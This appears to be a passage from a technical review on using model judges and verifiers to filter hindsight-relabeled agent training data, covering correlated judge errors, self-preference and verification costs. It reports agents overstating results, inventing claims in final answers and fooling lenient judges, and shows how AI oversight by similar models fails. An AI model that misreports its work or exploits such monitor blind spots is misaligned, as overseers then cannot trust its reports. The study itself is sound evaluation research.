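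The models named in these results, such as GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are older than those in Subramanian's test, so newer judges may do better. If they don't, filtering could miss wrong labels, because a labeler that reads an agent's confident summary is likely to write a task that matches it, and the judge then sees a task and a summary that agree. Filtering would also favor agents that overstate their results, because it would remove more of the failures that agents report honestly.

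### Judging the outcome or the steps

Some judges read only the end of a run, which takes less compute. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how this affects accuracy, using a simulated customer-support desk with seven tools. A script handled each case correctly, and a program then inserted a single fault into a copy of the run, such as issuing a refund without first checking whether the customer was eligible. The correct answer was therefore known for all 400 runs (100 clean and 300 faulty).

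The judge was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. In the outcome-only version, it read the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was the same as for the clean run. It flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faulty runs for these four types, but it flagged the clean originals just as often, so these rates do not show that it detected the faults. Across all clean runs, it falsely flagged 33 percent.

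Mohammadi therefore recommends a paired measure:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged).

Δ was exactly zero for the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It was 0.16 for all faults together, although the judge flagged 61 percent of the faulty runs.

When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Both the extra information and the instruction contributed. A judge that saw every step but had to assess only the reply reached a Δ of 0.69 on these faults, compared with 1.00 for the judge told to check each step. Taking the majority of three samples again did not measurably improve the results. A smaller Llama model with the step-by-step prompt flagged 99 percent of the faulty runs but also every clean run.

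Hindsight labels can produce a case much like the unchanged reply. Suppose two agents end on the page for the cheapest kettle in a shop, the first after comparing all the prices and the second after opening the first result. A judge that reads only the last page has to treat the label "Find the cheapest kettle" the same way for both runs, although only the first run demonstrates the task.

Checking each step introduced its own weakness, because the judge often missed one type of fault, in which the agent's reply included a promise that nothing in the run supported. Of four such promises, the step-by-step judge flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. NNetNav's demonstrations could contain similar errors, because a model writes each run's final answer afterward. A judge that carefully checks every click could still accept an answer that the pages don't support.

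The step-by-step judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its false alarm rate still extends to 3.6 percent. If only 5 percent of runs were faulty, a 3.6 percent rate would make nearly half of its flags wrong, compared with about 91 percent of the outcome-only judge's flags. The support desk's scripted runs are also only six steps long. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), judges assess every step of desktop runs that can last hundreds of steps, deciding which of dozens of subgoals the agent was pursuing and whether it made progress. Several models returned errors because the runs contained too many images or were too long to process. For runs of that size, a developer may have to go back to summaries or selected screenshots, which can leave out the step that would have shown the label to be wrong.

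## When the judge makes the same mistakes as the labeler

A judge's true negative rate is an average over every kind of invalid label, but a filter has to catch the particular errors its labeler makes. If a labeler tends to call the first search result the cheapest product, a judge that tends to make the same mistake will let that error through, no matter how many other errors it catches. An error that the labeler makes and the judge misses is a shared blind spot.

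Some developers try to avoid shared blind spots by requiring approval from two judges. How much this helps depends on how often both judges approve the same invalid pairs.

### Two judges and one bad label

Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of invalid pairs that each judge accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their verdicts on those pairs. The share of invalid pairs that both accept is

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁) · f₂(1 − f₂)).

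AgentHER's single judge accepted 10 of the 29 invalid pairs (34.5 percent) in the audit. The table shows the effect of adding another judge that accepts invalid pairs at the same rate. The last column assumes 1,000 pairs from a labeler whose labels are valid 30 percent of the time.

| Correlation | Invalid pairs that both accept | Left out of 700 invalid pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 83 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 162 |
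| 1 | 34.5% | 241 |

At a correlation of 1, the judges accept exactly the same invalid pairs, so the extra judge removes none of them.

Verdicts can be correlated even when the judges have nothing in common, because some invalid labels are harder to spot than others. Suppose every judge accepts an invalid pair x with probability f(x), and the judges decide independently of each other. The share that two judges both accept is the average of f(x)², which equals

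f² + Var[f(x)],

where f is the average of f(x). For example, suppose a quarter of the invalid labels are deceptive and pass each judge 90 percent of the time, while the rest pass 16 percent of the time. Each judge still accepts 34.5 percent of invalid pairs overall, but both accept 22 percent, nearly twice the figure for uncorrelated verdicts. Even with five judges, 15 percent of the invalid pairs would pass all of them, compared with 0.5 percent if the verdicts were uncorrelated.

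Adding judges also changes which errors remain. In this example, deceptive labels make up 25 percent of the invalid pairs before filtering, 65 percent after one judge and 91 percent after two. The filtered dataset contains fewer errors, but most are of the same kind, so they are less likely to average out in training.

### Where the correlation comes from

A labeler and a judge may make the same mistake because they are the same or similar models, because they read the same incomplete record of the run, or because the labeler wrote the label to fit the run the judge checks. These causes often occur together, as in NNetNav, where one Llama model writes and grades labels from the same summaries.

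The effect of using the same model as labeler and judge is hard to isolate, because a judge that approves its own mistakes may simply approve most mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect with six small vision-language models. Each model answered questions about medical images, then judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers. Some of this was general leniency, and some models made mistakes that every judge was likely to accept. After the researchers adjusted for both, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it.

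Hiding the answer from the judge did not solve the problem. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they repeated the same error, or gave a compatible one, 79 percent of the time. A labeling model that describes a run again from scratch may also repeat its own misreading. However, this evidence comes from medical images, which are very different from web pages, and from models with at most about 8 billion parameters.

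Incomplete evidence causes shared errors no matter which models the developer uses. If two runs differ only in whether the agent compared prices, a judge that isn't shown the comparison will accept the label "Find the cheapest kettle" equally often for both. The judge's true positive rate on such runs therefore equals its false positive rate, so filtering doesn't change the ratio of valid to invalid pairs, even with many judges from different companies given the same evidence.

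A judge that has the evidence may still not use it. Jin and colleagues replaced each medical image with a similar one from the same dataset and asked the judges for their verdicts again. The judges repeated 66 percent of their wrong acceptances and 70 percent of their correct ones, which suggests that many verdicts depended little on the details of the image.

The remaining cause is specific to hindsight labels. An ordinary task is set before the run, so a failed run may miss it in obvious ways, such as ending on the wrong site. A hindsight label usually has the right site, product and pages because the labeler took them from the run. An invalid label may be wrong in only a single word, such as "cheapest". This should make invalid hindsight labels harder to detect than ordinary failures, but there is little evidence of a difference. AgentHER's judge rejected 66 percent of invalid labels,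 about the same as other judges of that period on ordinary tasks.

AgentHER allows a few retries, which can make this problem worse. Suppose a run supports no valid label, and each attempt has an independent 12 percent chance of passing both judges. The chance that at least one of three attempts passes is then 1 − 0.88³, or about 32 percent, close to the 34.5 percent for a single attempt with one judge. But Ding reports an average of only 1.27 labeling attempts per run, so retries probably account for few of AgentHER's errors. They would matter more in a system that retried until both judges accepted a label.

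### Three missing issues

In AgentHER's GitLab example, two models appear to miss the same labeling error. The agent was asked for open issues with no update in 30 days. It listed 11 open issues, filtered them to the 8 updated since April 9, 2026, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". GPT-4o-mini relabeled this as a request for all open issues with their labels and last-updated dates. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both approved the new label, with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91, although the agent had reported only 8 of the 11 open issues.

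Yet the agent's answer leaves out three issues. Nobody had updated those three since April 9, so they were probably the stale issues the user wanted. This suggests the original task was achievable.

This reading relies on a condensed example, and the full log could contain a longer answer that lists all 11 issues. If the printed version is accurate, a better label would have been "How many of my open issues have been updated since April 9?" That question fits the filter and the number 8, although the agent's remark that it found no stale issues would still be wrong.

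Qwen may have accepted the label because the label almost perfectly describes the first page the agent opened. A judge that looks for evidence of each part of the label will find it on that page, and will notice the error only if it compares the page with the agent's final answer. Missing evidence and a shared model are less likely explanations, because Qwen received the full trajectory, including the list of 11 issues, and comes from a different company than the labeler.

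### Two model families in AgentHER

Ding argues that two answers from the same model are not statistically independent, whereas agreement between models with different designs and training data reflects a genuine consensus. The audit of WebArena labels compared three versions of the system.

| Models that had to approve | Accepted pairs | Valid | Approximate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 169 | 94.1% | 10 |
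| Qwen, used twice | 142 | 95.6% | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Qwen | 137 | 97.1% | 4 |

The numbers are too small to establish Ding's conclusion that using different models drives the gain in precision. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the error rate overlap, at roughly 3 to 11 percent with GPT-4o-mini alone and 1 to 7 percent with both models. The more relevant comparison is between Qwen used twice and the two different models, which differ by about two pairs. The ToolBench audit gives the same order, with about 13, 8 and 5 errors, which makes an advantage for different families more plausible but still uncertain.

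Adding Qwen to GPT-4o-mini as an extra judge probably improved the filter, even though the intervals overlap. The accepted pairs appear to come from the same sample of 200. If they do, Qwen removed 6 of the 10 invalid pairs that GPT-4o-mini had accepted, but only 26 of the 159 valid ones. A judge that rejected pairs at random would very rarely do this well. It is unclear why Qwen would have helped.

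One possible reason is that Qwen read the full trajectory, while GPT-4o-mini based its confidence on the list of outcomes. Adding Qwen therefore changed both the model and the evidence. The version that uses Qwen twice doesn't separate the two effects either, because it also replaces GPT-4o-mini as the labeler. A cleaner test would give several judges the same labels and full trajectories, and vary only the model.

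The audit also provides little evidence about the correlation between the judges. Both models accepted the same 4 of the 29 invalid pairs, or 14 percent, close to the 12 percent expected if the judges were uncorrelated and each accepted 34.5 percent. But the confidence interval runs from about 5 to 31 percent, which is consistent with correlations from zero to about 0.8. Qwen's acceptance rate for invalid pairs is also unknown, because Ding doesn't report Qwen's verdicts on the pairs that GPT-4o-mini rejected.

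The choice of family made little difference to the trained agent. It completed 26.0 percent of the 200 WebArena test tasks when Qwen approved labels twice and 26.5 percent when both models approved them, a difference of one task.

### How similar models' errors are

In a larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions to measure whether different models make different mistakes. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a separate collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

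Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by 2 percentage points in the smaller collection and 7 in the larger one. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

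To compare models of different accuracy, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, defined the similarity of two models as

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often their answers agree and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The measure also takes into account how much probability each model gives to each answer.

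Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51 against 41 percent). In a comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The researchers did not establish the cause, and multiple-choice questions can't reproduce every way a judge may misread an agent's run.

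Studies from 2026 found similar dependence among newer judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n judges with average correlation ρ:

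n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For Kohli's panel, n_eff is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. Some correlation is inevitable if certain items are hard for everyone, but difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Some items seem to have misled the models but not people.

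Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

The table below applies the formula for two judges to correlations from these studies, including *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check synthetic labels for online shopping. The results are only rough estimates for relabeling. The calculation assumes that each judge accepts 34.5 percent of invalid pairs, and the studies counted all errors, whereas the formula needs the correlation on invalid pairs alone.

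| Judges | Error correlation | Invalid pairs that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Same family, SynthAVE | 0.53 | 24% |
| Different families, SynthAVE | 0.34 | 20% |
| Gemini models, Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 21% |
| Frontier models from different companies, Hossain and colleagues | 0.42 | 21% |
| Frontier and small open-weight models, Hossain and colleagues | 0.07 | 13% |

Using a judge from a different model family helped in SynthAVE but made no difference among the frontier models. Pairing frontier and small models looks best, but the 13 percent figure is too optimistic, because the small models were much less accurate and would probably accept more invalid pairs. Adding five small models to six frontier models still improved the accuracy of a majority vote a little, from 90.0 to 91.5 percent on one dataset and from 67.3 to 71.3 percent on another. But on the first dataset, the three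 frontier models from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3 percent.

### When a different model does help

The best case for using a judge from another model family comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. It measured a judge's value as the judge's precision minus the solver's accuracy, which is the improvement a developer would get by sampling answers until the judge accepted one. Judges from a different family than the solver improved results most, while strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Even across families, judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. A developer should therefore measure how similar two models' errors are, rather than assume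 that models from different companies make different errors.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and writing produced by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A review by Claude in a new session and a review by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7 percent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, did no better than Claude. The study is small, and Song excluded one set of earlier reviews because their origin was uncertain.

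These results are compatible with Andrade and colleagues' finding that judges approve too many failed runs even when the judge and the agent come from different model families. Most of the runs in that study came from an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 55 percent of the failed runs, while Qwen3-235B rejected 51 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 44 percent, so sharing a model with the agent can't be the main reason for the leniency. The researchers also left out the agent's own text, so the judges weren't just favoring a familiar style. They conclude that judges from other families, even several at once, are not enough to remove the bias.

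Their experiment varied the relationship between agent and judge, but a relabeling system also has a labeler. A judge from a different family than the agent could still be the same model that wrote the label. The study shows that judges from many families are lenient, but not how often a judge shares a particular labeler's mistakes.

### Defects that a judge notices but does not report

Judges can also share a blind spot because of their instructions. *Catching One in Five* examines the automated quality checks on an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of test conversations, and the system's automatic gate caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none.

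The judge was better at spotting problems within a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language. It tended to miss problems that required comparing several turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer had never ordered. The GitLab error is similar, because the judge can spot the three missing issues only by comparing the agent's answer with an earlier page.

But the judge often detected more problems than the gate's results suggest. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the cart or order confirmation. The scoring form had only three categories (the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization), and the judge recorded 113 of the 114 problems under tone of voice. These records did not affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.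 The study therefore attributes most of the missed defects to the form and the gate rather than to the model's inability to detect them.

These figures come from one agent, and the test conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. People missed defects too. When two annotators independently reviewed 80 conversations, one found 15 defects and the other 9, with 8 in common.

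A model from another company would have had the same three categories and the same disconnected gate. AgentHER's verifier may have a milder version of this problem. It is instructed to check whether the run fully satisfies the new task, but its rule is to accept a label if the observations support every claim in it. "List all open issues assigned to me" contains few claims beyond the existence of such issues, and the page with 11 issues supports them. A judge could follow this rule carefully and still accept an answer that leaves out three of the 11 issues.

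## Checks that add evidence the labeler did not have

Some checks bring in new information. An agent can attempt the labeled task, a verifier can examine screenshots that the labeler never received, a program can query a website's database, and a person can read the whole run. These checks all take more resources than a judge's verdict, but adding judges helps little when they all read the same record of a run and miss the same error. Each check still misses some kinds of bad label.

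### Turning the label back into an instruction

The round trips in *BAGEL* test a label by giving it to an agent. One model, Google's PaLM 2, plays every role with a different prompt. Starting from an explored run τ₀, it alternates between labeling the current run and attempting the label:

g_t ∼ p_label(· | τ_t)

τ_{t+1} ∼ p_agent(· | g_t)

g_t is the label for the current run τ_t, and τ_{t+1} is the new attempt. The same model also filters the pairs, and the system runs for at most five rounds.

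When an agent attempts the labeler's instruction, the website's response provides new evidence. Suppose the labeler describes the kettle run as "Find the cheapest kettle with free returns". An agent given this task may sort the kettles by price and read the returns terms, which makes the label valid for the new run. If the shop offers no free returns, the attempt fails, and the labeler's next input is a run in which the agent looked for free returns and found none.

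Repeated round trips also change which runs are common. If p_k(τ) is the distribution of runs after k rounds, then

p_k(τ) = Σ_{τ′, g′} p_{k−1}(τ′) · p_label(g′ | τ′) · p_agent(τ | g′).

Runs that fit no instruction and results of impossible instructions become rarer with each round. But easy tasks also replace hard ones. Suppose every run completes either a hard task or an easy one, and the labeler always identifies which. The agent always succeeds at the easy task, but when it attempts the hard one, it succeeds 40 percent of the time and otherwise completes the easy one. If half the runs complete the hard task at first, 20 percent do so after one round, 8 percent after two and 0.5 percent after five. The filter limits this drift because the system stops at the first pair the filter accepts.

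*BAGEL* used the stored pairs as worked examples in an agent's prompt. On ten difficult MiniWoB++ tasks, the agent scored 46.8 without examples, 53.0 with examples the model had labeled once, and 61.0 with examples from the full round trips. When the researchers removed the pairs in which the run did not achieve its instruction, the score rose by another 7 points. Wrong pairs that survived the round trips and the filter had therefore lowered the score by almost as much as the 8 points gained from the repeated rounds.

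The examples also had weaknesses unrelated to validity. Every stored example for a flight-booking task used a December flight date, while the test dates were spread more evenly. The examples for a search task involved finding the second result or the third page. The test involved finding results such as the ninth, which required the agent to keep count across pages, and the examples improved its score by only 5 points. A round trip tests whether an instruction and a run match, so it can't detect instructions that are too similar or too easy.

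### What a second attempt can show

The system in *Improving Language Agents through BREW* makes one new attempt at each relabeled task, and these attempts turned roughly half of the failing runs into passing ones. The relabeled tasks may therefore have been harder than the rise in passing runs from 50 to 66 percent suggests. The two figures don't quite agree, since turning half of the failures into passes would have raised the pass rate to 75 percent.

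When a new attempt fails, the task may be impossible or the agent may have made a mistake. An agent that completes feasible tasks of a certain kind 60 percent of the time fails 40 percent of them on a single attempt, but only about 6 percent three times in a row. More attempts make the test fairer but multiply the compute it needs.

A successful rerun shows that the task is feasible, but not that the original run carried it out. If an agent finds the cheapest kettle on a rerun, the new run is a good demonstration, but the original run still includes no price comparison. A developer who uses reruns only as a test and then trains on the original runs would keep the error that the rerun corrected.

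Trivial labels pass this check more easily than useful ones because a rerun tests whether a task is feasible, not whether its label is specific. An agent told to "open a product page" will succeed almost every time. Suppose a system starts with equal numbers of trivial and useful labels, and the agent completes 95 percent of the trivial tasks and 40 percent of the useful ones. If the system keeps only the successes, about 70 percent of them will be trivial.

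The developer also needs a way to check whether the new attempt succeeded. A benchmark's scripts test its original tasks, so they can't grade a rewritten one. If the developer uses a model judge, an agent that again opens the third result and calls it the cheapest may fool the judge just as the first run did. SynthAgent's conflict test wouldn't show whether the attempt succeeded either.

Reruns are also expensive. Ding describes new runs as orders of magnitude more expensive per pair than a relabeling call. On a live website, a rerun may also place a second order, or the kettle may have sold out.

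### A verifier that searches every screenshot

A better verifier can find evidence in the existing run without having the agent repeat the task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a system of prompts and code from Microsoft Research, and attributes its accuracy to four design principles.

One principle covers how to write the rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A model writes it from the task alone, before any model reads the run, for the same reason that requirements are written first in self-grounded verification. The criteria must be specific, follow from the task, and not overlap, or else a run loses points several times for one mistake. For a task about finding a concert and songs by the artists, an earlier version of the rubric included criteria for ticket information and links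 that the user had never requested. According to Rosset and colleagues, good rubric design alone produced about half of the improvement in agreement with people.

The verifier also separates process from outcome. The process score is

r_proc = (points earned) / (points available),

counted over the criteria that apply to the run. The outcome is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A related principle is that obstacles outside the agent's control, such as a login wall or a sold-out product, don't lower the process score. An agent that reaches the right kettle but can't log in to buy it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

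A hindsight label is valid only if the run achieved the outcome it describes. "Buy this kettle" is invalid for the run that stopped at the login page, however sensible the agent's steps were. But the process score can help a developer filter out lucky successes, such as a run where the agent opened the first result and it happened to be the cheapest.

The remaining principle is to use evidence from the whole run without putting every screenshot into one prompt. A model scores each screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the verifier examines the most relevant ones for each criterion. For "Find the cheapest kettle with free returns", it would probably select the search results for "cheapest" and the returns policy for "free returns". The Universal Verifier also scores the rubric from the agent's text and then again with the screenshots, which helps it notice invented claims. In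 one run, the agent reported that a model had improved a captioning score by 6.2 percent, but the page in its screenshots showed 2.8 percent.

### How much of the gain comes from the design

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two older judges, from the WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web tests, on 140 runs labeled by their own experts and 106 runs labeled by annotators at the company Browserbase. The table gives the results for outcomes.

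| Verifier and model | Failures accepted, internal | Successes accepted, internal | Failures accepted, Browserbase | Successes accepted, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 76% | 60% | 88% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 56% | 28% | 82% |
| Online-Mind2Web judge, o4-mini | 22% | 67% | 40% | 88% |
| Online-Mind2Web judge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 43% | 26% | 71% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 68% | 8% | 69% |

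Giving the older judges the newer model made them much stricter, but they also rejected more real successes, so their overall agreement with people changed only modestly. On the internal runs, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.43 for the WebVoyager judge and fell from 0.44 to 0.33 for the other judge, compared with 0.64 for the Universal Verifier. The researchers conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design. But the model also matters a great deal when the judge is used as a filter. The newer model alone cut the WebVoyager judge's false acceptances on the internal set from 45 to 10 percent.

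The Browserbase results are the fairer test because the developers had tuned the verifier against the internal labels over 32 experiments. If 30 percent of hindsight labels were valid and the Browserbase rates held, the Universal Verifier would have about 79 percent precision. The WebVoyager judge would have 39 percent with GPT-4o and 56 percent with GPT-5.2.

Rosset and colleagues also report that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. On the Browserbase runs, its kappa with people was 0.58, while two annotators had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 with each other. The verifier's kappa was 0.39 with the verdicts annotators gave before seeing its reasoning and 0.63 with the verdicts they gave afterwards, so some of the agreement may depend on their having read that reasoning.

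But the mistakes described in those arguments were often real. Annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. One task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the filters correctly and sorted by price, and an annotator trusted the result until the verifier's output showed that the same list had a cheaper car.

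The Universal Verifier needed about 65 model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots, whereas AgentHER used 4.27 per run in total to detect failures, label and verify. The Universal Verifier also discards roughly three in ten successful runs and, like self-grounded verification, accepts trivial labels.

### When a program rejects everything

A program can check facts that no screenshot shows, such as whether an order exists in a shop's database. It can also compare the price of every kettle, including those the agent never opened. But each new hindsight label needs its own program, and paying people to write thousands of them would defeat the purpose of automatic labeling.

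*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write verifiers, programs that must accept every valid solution to a task and reject every invalid one. An agent received a task and access to the environment and wrote a verifier, which the researchers then ran on hidden examples of valid and invalid solutions. The benchmark has 222 tasks, with 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid examples. The tasks involve calling online tools, changing an environment's state, and repairing software.

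The verifiers written by the 19 models rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of valid ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best overall, with rates of 94.6 and 67.4 percent. The model judges of 2025 mostly erred the other way, by accepting invalid solutions.

Most of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. In separate experiments with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 verifiers did this, depending on the setting, and they caused over 93 percent of false rejections. Such a verifier has a perfect true negative rate but is useless as a filter because it also rejects every correct solution.

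One banking task allowed the agent to look up a customer's past disputes, but the generated verifier's list of permitted tools omitted this lookup. The verifier therefore classified the lookup as a forbidden change and rejected all nine valid solutions. In a shopping task, a verifier had to identify three office products by keyword. Its list lacked "headphones", so it counted only two products and rejected every solution.

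The agents could test their verifiers before submitting them, but the tests often missed these errors. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers. For eight of them, the agent had tested only solutions that avoided the faulty rule. For the other eight, the agent submitted the verifier even though no valid solution had passed it. More reasoning effort hardly changed the overall scores, perhaps partly because the agents ran out of test executions. Yin and colleagues suggest checking every rule against the task and trying solutions that differ in permitted ways, though they haven't measured how well this works.

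Hindsight relabeling makes this error especially hard to notice because a developer typically has one run for each label. If the verifier rejects that run, the label may be wrong, or the verifier may reject everything. The developer can't tell which until the verifier has accepted at least one solution known to be valid. A strong agent could produce one in a few new attempts, but this again requires reruns.

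The lost data is also unlikely to be a random sample. On average across models, the verifiers accepted 79 percent of valid solutions to tool-call tasks but only 28 percent of those to tasks that depend on interactions or the resulting state. The latter tasks are closer to shopping or changing an account setting. A filter with these rates would leave an agent with few examples of the actions that matter most to users.

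Established benchmark checks aren't always reliable either. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and removed 45 because of faults in the original materials. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

### Choosing pairs for people to read

People can recognize invented purposes and trivial goals that automatic checks miss, but they only have time to review some of the pairs, so it matters which ones they review. An audit should include rejected pairs as well as accepted ones, so that reviewers can tell how many valid labels the filter discards.

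A simple random sample contains few examples of a rare but systematic error. If 3 percent of labels contain the word "cheapest", a sample of 200 contains about six of them. Nobody knows the error type before reading the pair, but developers can group pairs by visible features that tend to go with certain errors:

- words such as "cheapest" or "best", which require a comparison;
- verbs such as "investigate" or "vet", which may express an invented purpose;
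- very short labels on long runs, which may be trivial;
- final pages that look like confirmations.

They can then read a fixed number from each group, and a few dozen from outside every group to find errors that nobody anticipated.

When a check samples some groups more heavily than others, its results need to be weighted. Suppose a judge accepts 2,535 of 3,000 pairs and rejects 465. A person reads 100 accepted and 100 rejected pairs and finds that 94 of the accepted pairs and 39 of the rejected pairs are valid. Without weights, the judge appears to accept 94 of 133 valid pairs (71 percent) and reject 61 of 67 invalid ones (91 percent). But each accepted pair in the sample represents about 25 pairs in the collection, while each rejected pair represents fewer than 5. With these weights, the true positive rate is 93 percent and the true negative rate is 65 percent.

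Readers also need to see the full run and answer separate questions: whether each claim in the label is true, whether the run finishes the task, whether the label adds a purpose, and whether it covers most of what the agent accomplished. Seeing the original task would also help them notice when the labeler has removed the hard part of that task.

Even careful readers overlook errors. When Rosset and colleagues reexamined 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had marked as successes, they judged 8 to be failures. Some of the other runs marked as successes that the judges of late 2026 rejected on that benchmark may therefore have been failures too. In the coffee-ordering conversations from *Catching One in Five*, one annotator found 15 defects and the other found 9, with 8 in common, so together they found 16. The usual capture–recapture estimate of the total is 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17. This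 estimate assumes that the annotators overlooked defects independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle ones, the true number is higher.

A two-stage audit like Browserbase's could help. A person gives a verdict, reads a verifier's objections, and then gives a second verdict. Keeping both verdicts lets the developer see how much the verifier influenced the result.

### Estimating the share of valid labels

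The weighted audit already gives the share of valid labels in the collection that people sampled, which is 85.5 percent in the example. For the next collection, the developer can turn to the Rogan–Gladen estimator. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, it follows from writing the judge's acceptance rate A as a mixture of correct and mistaken acceptances:

A = TPR · π + (1 − TNR) · (1 − π).

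Solving for π, the share of valid labels, gives the estimator. With the rates from AgentHER's audit, TPR = 0.93 and TNR = 0.655, an acceptance rate of 84.5 percent gives

π = (0.845 + 0.655 − 1) / (0.93 + 0.655 − 1) = 0.500 / 0.585 ≈ 0.855.

About 85.5 percent of the labels are valid. This figure has to match the audit because all three inputs come from it. If the same judge accepted 70 percent of the labels in a new collection, the estimated share of valid labels would be about 61 percent. The estimate falls faster than the acceptance rate because the judge also accepts many invalid labels.

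The acceptance rate must cover the same population of runs as the audit. Ding reports that the single-judge version accepted 78.0 percent of all 3,000 failed WebArena runs, and using that rate gives an estimate of 74 percent. But AgentHER dropped some runs before labeling, including looping runs that make up about 9 percent of the total. Excluding those looping runs raises the acceptance rate to about 86 percent and the estimate to 88 percent.

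### How certain the estimate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the estimate. If the judge reads n new pairs, and its error rates come from an audit with m₁ valid and m₀ invalid pairs, then

Var(π) = [A(1 − A)/n + (1 − π)² · TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + π² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)².

Judging more new pairs shrinks only the first term. With AgentHER's audit of 171 valid and 29 invalid pairs and a new collection of 3,000, the 95 percent confidence interval around 85.5 percent is about 78 to 93 percent. If the judge accepted 52 percent of the collection, the estimate would be 30 percent, plus or minus 21 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the audit's small number of invalid pairs, only 29. An audit of the same size with 163 invalid and 37 valid pairs would roughly halve the margin, to about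 10 points.

Yet a developer who can get 200 human labels may do better to use them on the new collection. Having people label 200 random pairs from it would give a margin of error of about 6 points without any correction. Lee and colleagues show that when a judge's two rates are equal, both must exceed about 85 percent before the corrected estimate can beat a human audit of the same size. None of the seven judges they compared was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, but GPT-4.1 Mini was on an easier test.

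*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimator becomes unstable when TPR + TNR is close to 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Catching One in Five* points out that a gate that never flags a defect provides nothing to correct. The formula can also give impossible results. If AgentHER's judge accepted 30 percent of a new collection, the formula would give −8 percent, most likely because the judge's error rates had changed.

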